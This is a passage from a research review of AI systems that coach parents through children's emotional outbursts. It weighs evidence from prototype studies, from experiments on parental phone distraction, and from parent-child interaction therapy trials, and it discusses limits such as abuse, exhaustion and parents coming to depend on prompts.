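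The comparison also can't show that PACEE's design made the difference. PACEE ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, while Doubao used its own model, so a better model could explain some of the gap. Mei and colleagues suggest testing both designs on both models. Doubao also waited for parents to ask for help, whereas PACEE offered it unasked.

Parents were more satisfied after using PACEE (5.1 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale) and reported less effort and frustration. Their confidence in their parenting ability (self-efficacy) did not change significantly. As Mei and colleagues point out, one conversation was unlikely to change it, so this result is not evidence for or against PACEE.

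Parents used only some of the advice. PACEE produced 513 updates during the study, and the researchers counted 101 pieces of advice that parents accepted, most often suggestions to look for a solution together with the child. This may be healthy, because a parent who picks one suggestion in five still leads the conversation.

Although PACEE coaches parents, the children were well aware of it. Afterwards, 13 of the 16 drew it as a friendly figure, often a smiling cartoon animal. The pictures on the screen and the AI's own sentences reached the children too, so they saw it as a third party in the room.

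None of these children was in distress. They were discussing a set topic with a parent in a quiet room while a researcher monitored remotely. A conversation that lasts five minutes longer is probably good for a calm child talking about losing, but for a child in the middle of a tantrum, it could mean more questions that he can't answer. Mei and colleagues caution that livelier conversation is not evidence of effective emotion coaching.

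### Who talks when feelings run high?

Largely the same team then studied how much help parents want, and when. In *Adapting AI to the Moment*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built COMPASS, a system with six functions that a parent can switch on and off during a conversation. It can supply an example situation, suggest a sentence, comment on the parent's approach, summarise the conversation, speak aloud or make a picture.

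Twenty-one parents used COMPASS in a laboratory to talk with their children, aged six to eight, about a difficult subject such as a quarrel with a friend or criticism from a teacher. The parents then reviewed the recording with a researcher. They rated how they and the child had felt during each period between changes of settings, and explained why they had made each change.

Parents changed the settings about eight times per conversation and tried 41 of the 64 possible combinations. Suggested sentences and summaries were the most popular functions, and parents who felt mentally overloaded used both more. One parent kept three functions on at once because she was afraid she wouldn't know how to answer her child.

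Parents used example situations and suggested sentences less when the child was sad, angry or very worked up. This is a problem for anyone designing a coach for parents of upset children, because suggesting what to say is the most obvious way for it to help. A sentence on a screen takes time to read and may sound false when a parent says it to a crying child.

As emotions became more intense, parents relied more on summaries and on letting the AI speak to the child. They also let it speak more when they wanted to regulate the child's emotions. Some described it as a neutral third party, and one said it made her opinion more convincing to her child. A coach that starts out helping the parent can therefore end up doing some of the soothing itself.

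These patterns are suggestive at best. Parents who often changed settings each contributed many stretches of conversation, but simple correlations treat every stretch as independent evidence. Parents were also still exploring a new system. Their use of pictures more than doubled between the first and second halves of the sessions, perhaps because they had only just started trying them. The study measured no outcomes for the children, and a conversation about a teacher's criticism is much milder than a tantrum.

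In one parent's account, COMPASS brought parent and child together. The child climbed onto the parent's lap to match a picture COMPASS had made for a story.

#### A robot between parent and child

MiRo-E speaks to both parent and child from the start. Li and colleagues' pilot came closer to real stress than the other studies. In the first game, the parent read out the LEGO instructions but could not touch the bricks, while the child built without seeing them. In the second, they swapped roles. Each game had a 15-minute limit, and both families reported feeling stressed.

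The robot seems to have helped in some ways. After it led a breathing exercise, one of the two parents and both children took deep breaths on their own when stressed. Both parents said they paid more attention afterwards to their daughters' feelings and less to finishing the model. When the robot acknowledged the father's stress, he answered, "Finally, you notice me!" His reply suggests that a coach might do well to start with how the parent feels, whereas most of the systems here focus on what the parent says to the child.

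But the girls also turned to the robot for comfort. One girl, whose father was sitting across the table, tried to wake it from standby by saying, "Miro, can you talk to me? I am stressed." A coach meant to strengthen co-regulation would ideally have sent her to her father. The robot distracted the same girl even when it was inactive, although it did divert the other girl when she was close to a meltdown.

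The calming effect is hard to interpret because the game's timer stopped whenever the family interacted with MiRo-E. A break from the pressure that was upsetting them might have calmed them even without the robot.

MiRo-E also illustrates a trade-off between privacy and quality. Data protection rules kept Li and colleagues from sending the families' speech to an online service, so they ran a small language model on a local computer. Even with the small model, slow responses were a problem. PACEE used online services for both transcription and advice, which gave it access to a larger model but required sending recordings of the family over the internet.

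### Comparing the systems

These systems differ in who receives the AI's output and when, and the researchers measured quite different things.

| System | Who hears or sees the AI | When it responds | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecialTime | The parent, as a bar chart | Every 30 seconds during play | Accuracy on written sentences, skill counts, four parents' opinions |
| PACEE | The parent, and the child through pictures and some sentences | During a planned conversation and afterwards | Length of conversation, words, parents' ratings |
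| COMPASS | The parent, and the child if the parent allows it | When the parent switches a function on | Which functions parents chose, and in what circumstances |
| MiRo-E | Both | When a researcher triggers it | Behaviour and interviews in two families |
| AACessTalk | The parent sees advice, the child sees cards | At each turn, after a button press | Use at home, surveys and interviews |
| Shi and Choo's system | Nobody yet | After the event, from video | Agreement with three experts |

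AACessTalk provides the best evidence that families will use such a system in daily life. Choi and colleagues lent it to 11 South Korean families for two weeks. The families held 232 conversations with it, or about one and a half per family per day, and parents used its guidance in 78 per cent of their turns. The 78 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 101 accepted suggestions in the PACEE study, but the button may help explain it. Parents had a natural pause to read a suggestion when their turn began, whereas PACEE's users had to read while the conversation continued.

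These studies mostly concern whether advice arrives at a useful moment and whether parents act on it, the first two of the five links between a prompt and a child. PACEE's word counts give some information about the third link, the parent's response, but don't show whether the response was better. None of the studies measured how quickly an upset child settled, or what parents did once they no longer had the software.

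Researchers could fill one gap without coaching anyone, by testing a speech recogniser on the recordings some families already make of their children's outbursts to show to a therapist. With the families' permission, they could count how many of the parent's sentences the recogniser transcribes correctly over the screaming, in several dialects and at several distances from the phone. If it misses most of them, a coach that depends on the parent's words will have to wait until the child is quiet.

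## Parental phone use and the attention a coach takes

A coach meant to make a parent more responsive could make the parent less responsive at the moment its advice arrives, by drawing their attention to a screen. SpecialTime, PACEE and COMPASS show their advice on a screen, and a smartwatch alert also makes the parent look at a phone. Interruption by a parent's device, called technoference, is already common in families. How serious the problem is depends on which aspects of phone use disrupt parents and how often the coach interrupts.

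### When a parent looks down

Suppose the father has moved the pan and is kneeling beside his son when his phone lights up with a suggestion. He looks away from the boy to read it. His face goes still, because people rarely smile or frown at a child while reading something else. He answers the boy late and misses some of what the boy does.

The boy may scream louder to get his father's attention back, or he may give up. According to the University of Calgary, older children with a distracted parent may repeat themselves, act out or withdraw. Withdrawal is easier to overlook because a father who glances up at a quiet boy may think the advice has worked. A coach that relies on a microphone could make the same mistake.

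In *Tiny Screens, Big Impact*, Dinzinger, Greif and colleagues (2025) measured several of these changes in 65 mothers and their babies, who were six months old on average. They extended the still-face procedure by adding a phone task. Each mother played with her baby for two minutes, then either kept a still face or did a crossword on a phone for two minutes. She played with the baby again, then did the other task. The order of the two tasks was random. During the crossword, mothers could look at, talk to and touch their babies as much as they liked.

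| Average share of the time | Play | Mother on phone | Still face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother looks at the baby's face | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| Mother talks or makes sounds to the baby | 88% | 32% | 0% |
| Mother touches the baby soothingly | 18% | 15% | 0% |
| Baby protests | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Baby soothes itself, such as by sucking a hand | 22% | 18% | 22% |

The babies protested almost four times as much during the crossword as during play, and nearly as much as when their mothers ignored them completely. The babies' heart rates rose from about 137 to 142 beats per minute, while their mothers' fell from about 85 to 81. Dinzinger and colleagues suggest that the mothers may have become calmer or withdrawn from the interaction, but caution that heart rate can change for many reasons. Sitting with a crossword takes less effort than entertaining a baby, which could also explain the mothers' lower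 heart rates.

The mothers' slower heart rates show a problem with judging a coach by how calm the parent is, because a parent who has stopped paying attention may also be calm. An app that tracked the father's pulse could record an improvement while his son became more upset.

While using their phones, mothers kept up much of their touching, which doesn't require looking, but talked to their babies far less. During play, babies tended to protest less in the second after their mothers spoke, but Dinzinger and colleagues found no such link during phone use. A voice may comfort a baby less when the speaker is looking at a screen. However, two minutes is a short time to detect such a link, so the result is tentative.

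Once mothers put the phone away, they looked at and talked to their babies as much as before. The babies still protested 20 per cent of the time, though some of this may have been left over from the still-face procedure, which about half of them had been through.

### Answering messages during play

Parents are more likely to answer a message while playing with their baby than to do a crossword in front of a baby strapped into a seat. In *Just a second, mommy's here*, Mikić, Bergmann and colleagues (2025) asked 52 mothers of five- and six-month-olds to play with their babies for eight minutes, and for another eight while also answering up to four text messages as if a close friend wanted recommendations. Half of the pairs began with the texting session. Mothers could delay a reply if the baby needed them.

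On average, mothers used the phone for 3.3 of the eight minutes. They responded to 75 per cent of their babies' sounds during the texting phase, compared with 96 per cent during play, and took 1.67 seconds to respond instead of 0.89. Observers also rated the mothers as slightly less sensitive (5.2 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale).

The babies showed less pleasure while their mothers were texting, whether the texting came before or after play. It is less clear that texting upset them. Mikić and colleagues report that distress increased when texting followed play, but not when it came first. In both groups, however, average distress was higher in the second eight minutes than in the first, so the babies may have been getting tired. In the first eight minutes alone, the distress score was 15.9 with texting and 9.7 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 26.

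In the same study, babies whose mothers used the phone for longer were less distressed, and babies whose mothers did more to keep in contact during the texting task were more distressed. This is probably because mothers put the phone down and turned to the baby when the baby fussed. A researcher who found the same correlation in a survey, without video, could easily get the cause backwards and conclude that phone use calms babies.

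### Two brains slightly out of step

Van den Heuvel, Mosińska and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal technoference decreases brain-to-brain synchrony during mother-infant interaction*, looked for the same disruption in brain activity. They simultaneously recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 33 mothers and their babies, who were about nine months old. Each pair played for two minutes, then the mother looked at her phone and ignored the baby for two minutes. They repeated both steps and finished with more play.

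The researchers measured synchrony with an index from 0 to 1, where higher values mean that the timing of the two people's brain waves is more consistently related. In one frequency band, average synchrony fell from 0.364 to 0.357 the first time the mother turned to her phone, and from 0.367 to 0.358 the second time. It then rose to 0.373 in the final play session. In a slower band, synchrony fell only the first time she turned to her phone.

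These falls are statistically significant but small, at about 2 per cent. Earlier studies have linked higher synchrony with positive interaction, but nobody knows what a fall of this size means for a baby. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with the relationship, because a mother and baby share fewer sights and sounds when she reads and the baby watches her than when they look at each other and make sounds together. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also told the mothers not to respond, so they tested being ignored by someone holding a phone, which is harsher than ordinary phone use.

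The recovery is the more encouraging result. It is consistent with Tronick's view that a baby can cope with short mismatches if the parent repairs them, and it suggests that a coach wouldn't do lasting damage by distracting a parent for a few seconds. None of these experiments tested the effect of distracting a parent several times in every difficult moment for months.

### Parents' phones and children's development

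Toledo-Vargas and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics* combined 21 studies from ten countries, with 14,900 participants according to Mad in America. Children under five whose parents used devices more around them had lower scores for cognition, attachment and helpful behaviour, more emotional and behavioural problems, and more screen time of their own. The University of Wollongong's *Research finds parents' screen time may hinder child development* describes the associations as generally small but consistent.

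Harp, who reviewed the paper for clinicians on the website JournalFeed, points out that the studies generally don't show how much device use it takes to have an effect. They also measure broad categories of behaviour. Someone designing an AI coach can't use them to decide whether ten glances a day are harmless, or whether the risk begins at two hours.

The meta-analysis can't establish that phones cause these problems either. Stress is a plausible common cause. A parent with money worries, for example, may use a phone more and have less patience, and the child might struggle just as much without the phone. *Correlates of mobile device use in young children*, another meta-analysis, found that children under six used mobile devices for longer when their parents were more stressed or used devices more themselves. The effect can also run the other way, as with tablets given to children, if a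 crying child drives a tired parent to the phone.

*Maternal Smartphone Use and Regulatory Disorders of the Infant* (Berghöfer, Wrenger and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The study used a survey of 5,954 German parents of babies and more detailed interviews with 972 of the mothers who were under psychological or social strain. In the interviewed group, 61.5 per cent of the babies whose mothers often used a phone while feeding or playing with them had problems with crying, feeding or sleeping, compared with 41.6 per cent of the others.

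After Berghöfer and colleagues adjusted for mental illness, education and other factors, excessive crying was most consistently linked to how stressed parents felt when the baby interrupted their phone use. The odds of excessive crying were 1.37 times as high among babies whose parents reported this stress (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.81). The researchers conclude that this stress matters more than how often parents use their phones. But only 56 of the interviewed mothers were frequent users, so the study could have missed an effect of frequency. A baby who cries all day is also likely to make any interruption more stressful.

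If irritation at being interrupted does matter, a coach could cause some of it. A father reading the coach's advice may be annoyed when his son pulls at his sleeve.

Long-term studies give some idea of what comes first, but they don't rule out other explanations. In *Screen Use and Children's Language Development From Ages 5 to 7 Years*, Yang, Furnes and colleagues (2026) tested 747 Norwegian children once a year. Children's scores on a word-comprehension test grew by 0.42 points less per year for each extra hour a day their main caregiver spent on a smartphone. Most other measures of screen use did not predict language growth. The phone measure included time the caregiver spent away from the child, and the study concerned language, not emotion.

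*Parental Technoference and Child Problematic Media Use* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found a clearer association (r = 0.296) between parents' technoference and children's excessive media use. However, the average age was nearly 14, and the association was weaker in studies that followed children over time than in those that measured everything at once. Neither study adds much to the case that a parent's phone use harms a young child's self-regulation. The experiments are better evidence of harm, but the harm they show lasts only minutes.

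### Is a phone worse than a paper form?

Parents get distracted without phones too. In *Effects of digital and non-digital parental distraction on parent-child interaction and communication*, Chamam, Forcella and colleagues (2024) tested whether the screen itself matters. Fifty parents, mostly mothers, played with their children, aged one to three, for five minutes. For the next five minutes, a third of the parents filled in a questionnaire on a tablet while they played, a third filled in the same questionnaire on paper, and the rest kept playing.

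The distracted parents' sensitivity fell from 4.46 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. Ratings of how well parent and child responded to each other fell further, from 4.46 to 3.21, and the children became less involved and more withdrawn. The tablet and paper groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

The result is good evidence that paper distracts parents too, but weaker evidence that it distracts them exactly as much as a tablet does, because each group had only 16 or 17 families. A study that small can reliably detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation. The tablet also showed only a dull questionnaire, so it lacked much of what makes a parent's own phone hard to put down, such as messages from friends.

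Other researchers have found phones to be worse than other distractions. Dinzinger and colleagues cite two studies in which smartphone use reduced parents' responsiveness or joint attention more than paper tasks or other activities did. Mikić and colleagues describe an experiment with ten-month-olds whose mothers either answered messages on a phone, answered an experimenter's questions aloud, or played without interruption. Both interruptions raised the babies' heart rates and upset them, but the phone upset them more. In a study by Gaudreau and colleagues, which Chamam and colleagues cite, parents asked fewer information-seeking questions when distracted by a phone than when distracted by something else, but the phone had no greater effect on the other measures.

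These findings could all be right, because the tasks differed in how much they occupied parents' eyes and thoughts. A questionnaire makes a parent look down whether it is on paper or a tablet. A mother talking to someone in the room can keep glancing at her baby, and the baby can hear her voice. When she writes a text message, she looks at the phone and is silent. On this explanation, whether the task is on paper or a screen matters less than where the parent is looking and how absorbing the task is.

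If phones are worse than other distractions because they turn a parent's eyes and face away from the child, or because one message leads to another, a coach that speaks through an earpiece avoids most of the harm. If any competing task is just as bad, an earpiece helps little, and the coach has to interrupt less. The experiment with ten-month-olds gives some support to both views, because babies were upset when their parent talked to the experimenter, but less than when their parent texted.

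Unlike a crossword or the other distractions, advice such as "look at his face" directs a father's attention back to his son. A coach could therefore gain more attention for the child than it takes. None of the distraction experiments tested this, since they all gave parents something irrelevant to do. Researchers could compare the same advice through an earpiece and on a screen, with irrelevant speech as a third condition, and count how many of the child's signals the parent missed in each.

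Unlike a phone, an earpiece may also have the disadvantage that the child can't see what the parent is paying attention to. Dinzinger and colleagues suggest that babies found the phone less disturbing than the still face partly because they could see what their mothers were doing. If a father stops mid-sentence and stares past his son to listen to the earpiece, the boy sees a blank face for no obvious reason. Short remarks from the coach would limit this, and a four-year-old can understand "someone is helping me listen better" if his father explains it before they need the coach.

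### An attention budget

PACEE shows how quickly advice can add up. Mei and colleagues recorded 513 updates to its advice in 16 conversations that lasted an average of 892 seconds:

16 × 892 ÷ 513 ≈ 28 seconds between updates

If a parent takes three seconds to read each update, reading would take up 3 of every 28 seconds, or about 11 per cent of the conversation. The three seconds are an assumption, since the researchers didn't report how long parents looked at the advice. The figure would be 4 per cent at one second per update and 18 per cent at five. Many parents probably skipped some updates, but this calculation also leaves out the effort of working out what the child has just said or done after reading one.

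At the same rate, the father would get about eleven updates in a five-minute tantrum and spend half a minute, or 10 per cent of the time, reading them. That total is not alarming in itself, because the mothers in the crossword experiment looked away from the baby's face for about 12 per cent of ordinary play, and those who were texting used the phone for about 42 per cent of the time.

The timing of the distraction is a bigger concern than the total time it takes. A parent playing normally with a baby can look away when the baby is busy with something else. A coach tends to send advice just after something has happened, such as the boy saying that his sister cheated, which is when he is most likely to look up for his father's reaction.

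Human coaches take up at least as much of the parent's time, but parents take in the coaching by listening. ABC coaches must comment at least once a minute, and the earlier example was 26 words long. PCIT therapists made about 44 short remarks in five minutes, averaging five words each. The table is based on an assumed speaking rate of 150 words a minute.

| Coach | Time between prompts | Length of a prompt | Share of the time | What it occupies |
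|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACEE | 28 seconds | 3 seconds (assumed) | 11% | Eyes |
| ABC, at the minimum rate | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 17% | Ears |
| PCIT | 7 seconds | 2 seconds | 30% | Ears |

A PCIT parent therefore listens to someone else for nearly a third of the session, and the therapy still improves parenting. This suggests that parents can take in a lot of spoken advice while still attending to the child, or at least that the benefits outweigh any loss of attention. But trials measure what parents do after weeks of coaching, not how many of the child's signals they miss while the therapist is talking, so they don't rule out that listening takes some attention away from the child.

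A ten-second ABC comment would also be far too long for a father trying to hear what his sobbing son is saying. A human coach in the room can see that the father is listening, and wait. Software would need to detect this too, and could, for example, hold back whenever the boy is speaking.

### What parents think of a coach for their own phone use

AI could also reduce technoference by telling parents when a device is distracting them. For *Parents' Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Technology Interference* (2021), Glassman, Humphreys and colleagues asked 280 American parents of children aged five or under about this idea in 2019. The parents imagined a "computer-assisted coach" at home that would use cameras and other data to give them feedback on their device use. They would be able to switch it off at any time.

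About two-thirds of the parents said they worried about how their device use affected their child, and about 65 per cent agreed that such a coach would help them notice sooner when a device was interfering with their caregiving. Their enthusiasm for the coach was lukewarm, averaging 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 6, almost exactly the midpoint. The scale also included more ambitious claims, such as that the coach would make them better parents. Parents who thought they used technology too much were the most receptive.

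Even this modest interest may overstate what parents would accept at home. None of them had used such a coach, and the survey question described it as designed to help them connect better with their child. A parent can like that idea and still object to a camera in the living room. The survey also predates the chatbots that many parents now use, which may have made them more or less interested.

Of the parents surveyed, 62.5 per cent agreed that they could not resist checking their device when it signalled a new message. Parents will therefore probably notice a coach's alert, but they may also see messages from work beside it. A father who picks up his phone to read "get down to his level" could still be holding it a minute later. Mikić and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by lending mothers a phone that received no private notifications, which no family could do in everyday life.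 A coach could at least hide other messages until the child has settled.

### Taking less of the parent's attention

The experiments and the attention budget suggest several ways to design a less distracting coach. Researchers have tested few of them directly.

| Design choice | How it would help | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Speech through an earpiece | Leaves the parent's eyes, face and hands free | Human coaching in PCIT, but not against a screen |
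| Vibration | Gives a signal without words or a screen | Not tested in the studies above |
| Phrases of about five words | Keeps each interruption to a couple of seconds | Brevity did not predict outcomes in one small PCIT study |
| Silence while the parent is responding well | Avoids interrupting what is already working | Not tested, though a parent asked for it |
| No other notifications | Stops one alert leading to other messages | Not tested as part of a coach |
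| Review after the child has settled | Takes no attention during the episode | Video feedback from people, and parents' opinions of PACEE's report |

An earpiece is the best-supported way to give advice during an interaction, but the father in the kitchen might not hear it over the screaming. He would feel a vibration, though it can't convey much, so he and the coach would need to agree on its meaning beforehand. One buzz might remind him to breathe out before he speaks. A wristband without a screen would be better than the phone in his pocket, because he might mistake the phone's vibration for a message and take the phone out.

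Phrases should be short for another reason besides speed. Mikić and colleagues describe two observational studies in which mothers who used their phones for longer were less sensitive to their children, while how often they used or picked up the phone made no difference. If longer use caused the lower sensitivity, several brief prompts may do less harm than one long explanation. The studies can't show that it did, and one was very small, but the result fits the idea that absorption in the phone is the main problem.

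An AI coach has reasons to speak even when the parent is doing well. PCIT and ABC coaches make a point of commenting when a parent does something right, and a coach that spoke only after mistakes would become unpleasant to listen to. However, one parent who advised on PACEE's design told Mei and colleagues that the AI should speak less when parents take the lead and step in when they struggle.

When the coach should speak may depend on how upset the child is. During play, a few words of praise distract the parent only briefly, and the child is unlikely to need the parent at that moment. When a father is holding his sobbing son, the praise can wait. The coach could tell him later that the crying eased after he stopped talking and held the boy. It would then speak during the episode only if the father seemed stuck or the boy might get hurt.

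A review afterwards also lets the coach say things that would be too long or too discouraging at the time. Eight of the 16 parents who tried PACEE said its analysis showed them shortcomings they had not noticed. One learned they had been interrupting their child. The trials of VIPP-SD's video feedback are stronger evidence that a review can change how parents respond. But the father would have to remember the lesson the next time his son lost a game, when the coach might only be able to buzz his wrist.

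## Where coaching the parent falls short

Even a coach that takes almost none of a parent's attention needs a parent who can come to the child, is safe to be near, and wants to do more than quiet the child. Some homes have no such parent, and others lack one on some evenings. Other objections apply to every family that uses a coach. It may record the home, it adds to someone's work, and it assumes one view of how to treat an angry child.

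### When no parent can come

A coach for parents can't help a child whose parent is at work or asleep after a night shift. The best reply is that it can coach whoever is there, so a grandmother with an earpiece could calm the child as the father would have.

If the parent is away but reachable, a device can connect the two. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) describes a robot that projects one family member's presence into another's space. Families experienced the contact differently depending on who started it, and it could feel intrusive when the robot did. This favours giving an upset child a button to call his father, rather than a toy that places the call automatically.

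Exhaustion and depression are harder to deal with because the parent is present but has little energy to comfort the child. A depressed mother may take a prompt as another sign that she is failing. Human coaching can ease some of this strain. In a trial with 151 mothers who had maltreated a child or were at high risk of doing so, Thomas and colleagues found that twelve sessions of PCIT reduced mothers' stress and made them more sensitive than mothers on a waiting list. But those mothers had a therapist, and a reduction in stress does not show that coaching treats depression.

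Some parents need treatment of their own. *A randomized controlled trial to assess the efficacy of Parenting-STAIR* describes a trial for mothers in the child welfare system who have post-traumatic stress disorder, with or without depression. Parenting-STAIR combines parent-child interaction therapy with therapy for the mother's trauma, and the trial compares it with the same number of supportive counselling sessions. An app that only suggests what to say to the child doesn't treat the parent's trauma.

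A toy or video that soothes the child directly can be better than nothing when the parent can't comfort him. If a boy's mother can't get out of bed and nobody else is there to comfort him, he can at least stroke a toy with a slowing heartbeat. If she is about to lose her temper, ten minutes of cartoons may protect them both. In either case, the boy still has to be safe and unhurt, with an adult within reach. If this happens every evening, the family needs another adult or treatment for the mother, and people who might help could miss that need if a toy keeps the boy quiet.

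### A toy that hands the child back

A toy could also calm the child for a few minutes and then leave the rest to the parent. *They Don't Come With a Handbook* develops such a design for Purrble, a plush animal with a simulated heartbeat. Its designers originally meant children to use it without relying on adults. In an earlier study, 29 families with children aged eight to ten took one home. In some families, parents began to react to feelings and talk about them differently, but in the rest, the child mostly used Purrble alone to calm down. Parents often thought of it as the child's, and some forgot they had it.

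The researchers' proposal starts with two siblings fighting. Their mother goes to the kitchen to calm down and sees the photo of Purrble she put on the fridge as a reminder. She opens an app to check the steps of emotion coaching, goes back, names her child's feeling and suggests some time with Purrble. Once the child is calm, she returns, listens, and asks them to teach Purrble what to do next time. The researchers wrote the scenario to discuss with parents, so it is not evidence that a real family would follow these steps.

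In this version, the mother starts the hand-over and always comes back. A toy that started by itself would need a plan for when a parent doesn't come. Stopping after two minutes might keep the toy from replacing the father, but if he is asleep, the boy loses his only comfort. The toy should call the father early and continue quietly until he arrives. The app could also count how often he comes. If he came nine times in ten during the first month but only four times in ten during the third, the toy would have become a substitute for him, even if the boy was calm.

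### When the child is afraid of the parent

The case for coaching parents depends on the parent being a source of comfort, which isn't true for some children. If a boy is screaming because his father has just hit him, an AI coach that responds to the scream by sending the father over brings the boy closer to the person he fears.

Human coaching can nevertheless help some parents who have hurt their children. Chaffin, Funderburk and colleagues (2011), in *A combined motivation and Parent-Child Interaction Therapy package reduces child welfare recidivism*, tested this with 192 parents whom a child welfare agency had referred for abuse or neglect. The parents had an average of six earlier referrals, and most had lost custody of all their children. The researchers first randomly assigned them to six sessions of motivational work or the usual introduction. The motivational sessions took place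 without the children and aimed to show parents what they could gain from the programme. The 153 parents who remained were then randomly assigned to twelve sessions of PCIT or the agency's usual parenting classes. Over a median of about two and a half years, the share of parents with a new child welfare report was:

| | PCIT | Usual parenting classes |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational sessions | 29% | 34% |
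| Usual introduction | 47% | 41% |

PCIT without the motivational sessions did no better than the usual services. Blueprints, an American register of tested programmes, calls these percentages clear evidence of benefit. That seems too strong, because the gap between 29 and 34 per cent amounts to two parents if the four groups were about equal in size. The case for the combination depends on a further analysis, which adjusted for how long each child had lived with the parent, since a parent whose child is in foster care has little chance to harm the child at home. In that analysis, parents who had both the motivational sessions and PCIT went significantly longer without a new report than each of the other three groups.

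An earlier trial by Chaffin's team found a larger difference. It included 110 parents with a confirmed report of physical abuse, and the PCIT group again had motivational sessions first. In that group, 19 per cent of parents had a new abuse report, compared with 49 per cent in a community programme. The figure was 36 per cent in a third group, which had PCIT plus help with problems such as depression, drug use and domestic violence. The difference between the two PCIT groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra services helped. Parents already struggling to attend one programme may have had too much to do.

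Behavioural parenting programmes have a less certain advantage over other active treatments. The review *Parenting Programs for the Prevention of Child Physical Abuse Recurrence* describes three trials that made this comparison, and only one found significantly less renewed abuse with the parenting programme.

The motivational sessions matter for software because an app usually starts with the advice. *Motivational Intervention Can Improve Retention in PCIT for Low-Motivation Child Welfare Clients* (Chaffin, Valle and colleagues, 2009) found that such sessions improved retention in PCIT. Even with therapists delivering PCIT, 41 of the 120 families assigned to it in the trial that Liao and colleagues analysed attended no sessions. The main report of that trial, *Randomized Trial of Parent–Child Interaction Therapy Improves Child-Welfare Parents' Behavior* (Skowron, Nekkanti and colleagues,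 2024), found that PCIT improved parents' self-regulation as well as their behaviour, which is encouraging for a parent who frightens a child by losing control.

#### What software cannot guard against

A therapist who hears a mother start to criticise her son can immediately suggest something better to say. Liao and colleagues explain that most physical abuse begins when a parent tries to make a child obey and the conflict escalates. Software might one day recognise that escalation from a rising voice, but none of these trials tested software.

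A parent can also switch the software off before hitting a child. A microphone can't detect a bruise, or a boy flinching when his father reaches past him. PCIT is unsuitable for parents who have sexually abused a child, so the trial excluded their families. An app that anyone can download would have to rely on parents to report their own abuse.

In the United States, therapists must report suspected abuse to the authorities. If an AI coach had to do the same automatically, the parents who most needed help would have reason to avoid it, and a false alarm over rough play could bring an investigator to a harmless family. But ignoring signs of abuse would be indefensible. A reasonable minimum is for the coach to stop giving behaviour advice when it detects violence and direct the parent to emergency help. Families already under child protection should use it only alongside a professional who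 regularly sees the child, and companies should not sell it as protection for the child.

### When the parent only wants quiet

A parent may understandably want a child to stop crying quickly, for example at the end of a twelve-hour day or when a baby has just fallen asleep in the next room. But the child may need something slower, such as several minutes of company while he cries. How a product handles this conflict depends largely on the measure its developers use to improve it.

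| What the developers optimise | Who benefits first | What could score well without helping the child |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of crying | Everyone within earshot | Sweets, a cartoon, a threat |
| Parents' ratings | The parent | Easy advice and plenty of praise |
| The child's self-regulation months later | The child | Very little, if observers measure it well |

Crying time and parent ratings are popular measures partly because they are quick to collect. Suppose a company advises half the parents whose sons are upset about losing to "put on a cartoon" and the other half to "sit beside him and say you know he's cross". The boys given cartoons stop crying after two minutes on average, and their parents rate the advice 4.7 out of 5. The others cry for six minutes, and their parents rate it 3.9. Within a week, the company would have two apparent reasons to recommend cartoons to everyone. It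 might take six months to find out which boys had become better at losing, and if the company had already switched everyone to cartoons, it would have no comparison group left.

Physiological measures have the same problem. *Inducing Calmness With Pocket-Sized Robotics* (2026) studies a small device that vibrates in a rhythm, which children match by pressing a button. The researchers look at heart rate and movement, which are suitable measures of whether the device calms a child in the short term. But a product designed only to reduce movement would score worse when a boy jumped up and ran to his father for a hug.

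Optimising for the child's later self-regulation could justify ignoring a parent who can't take any more tonight. Families are more likely to keep using a coach that sometimes just gets them through the evening, and a rested parent may respond better tomorrow.

A coach asked only to stop the noise should therefore help without lecturing the father. It should first ask him to check that the boy is safe and not hurt, hungry or ill. Then it can suggest the quickest thing that keeps the father involved, such as sitting with the boy on his lap and saying nothing. If the father says he can't do that, the coach can suggest a short cartoon and be honest about what the cartoon will do: "This will probably quiet him. Talk to him about the game when it ends." The coach should never suggest frightening the boy or giving him medicine to make him sleepy.

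Sometimes a parent urgently needs quiet because they are close to hurting the child. The right advice then is to put the child somewhere safe, leave the room for a few minutes and phone someone before attempting co-regulation.

### Parents who come to rely on prompts

Some of the parents who tried PACEE told Mei and colleagues they worried that relying too much on the AI's sentences might weaken their own ability to communicate. *The Technologically Mediated Motherhood Constellation* (Cerniglia and Cimino, 2026), a theoretical paper about mothers, phones and AI, argues that digital advice reassures some mothers when it confirms their intuition, while others come to depend on constant checking and grow less certain.

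Parents' use of a coach may not fade on its own. In the COMPASS sessions, Mei and colleagues found that parents let the AI speak to the child about 29 per cent more often in the second half than in the first. The conversations lasted only about twenty minutes, so the increase is weak evidence of what would happen over months of use.

Depending on prompts is a problem because parents also need to comfort a child in the bath, in the car and at a grandmother's house, often with no phone to hand. A father who waits for a prompt also responds later than one who has learned to notice his child's distress himself. It could be argued that this dependence is as harmless as relying on a calendar or glasses, since a boy is still comforted if his father needed a prompt from a watch to do it well.

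#### How long do skills last without the coach?

Parents trained in PCIT do keep some skills without a coach in their ear. In the trial that Liao and colleagues analysed, researchers filmed parents with their children for five minutes at a time, at the start and about eight months later. In child-led play, parents who had attended at least one session went from about three praises, reflections and descriptions to about ten, while parents in the comparison group stayed at about two. The parents who attended may have been more motivated, but a difference of 0.78 standard deviations remained when the researchers compared all parents by their randomly assigned group.

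The results were weaker for tidying up. Only about half of parents' commands were clear and direct, both before and after PCIT, and children didn't comply significantly more often than those in the comparison group. Many families had attended few sessions on commands. Still, a parent who carries a skill from coached play into uncoached play may not manage it when the child has to do something unwelcome, which is much closer to a tantrum.

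Longer follow-ups mostly measure the children rather than the parents. Blueprints describes a trial of 58 Mexican American families in which, an average of 16 months after treatment ended, children who had received PCIT still behaved better than those given the usual treatment. That result came from parents' reports, and the researchers observed the parents' skills only immediately after treatment. The pooled follow-ups of PCIT showed a much smaller advantage, so lasting gains are plausible but not guaranteed.

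#### Fading and switching off

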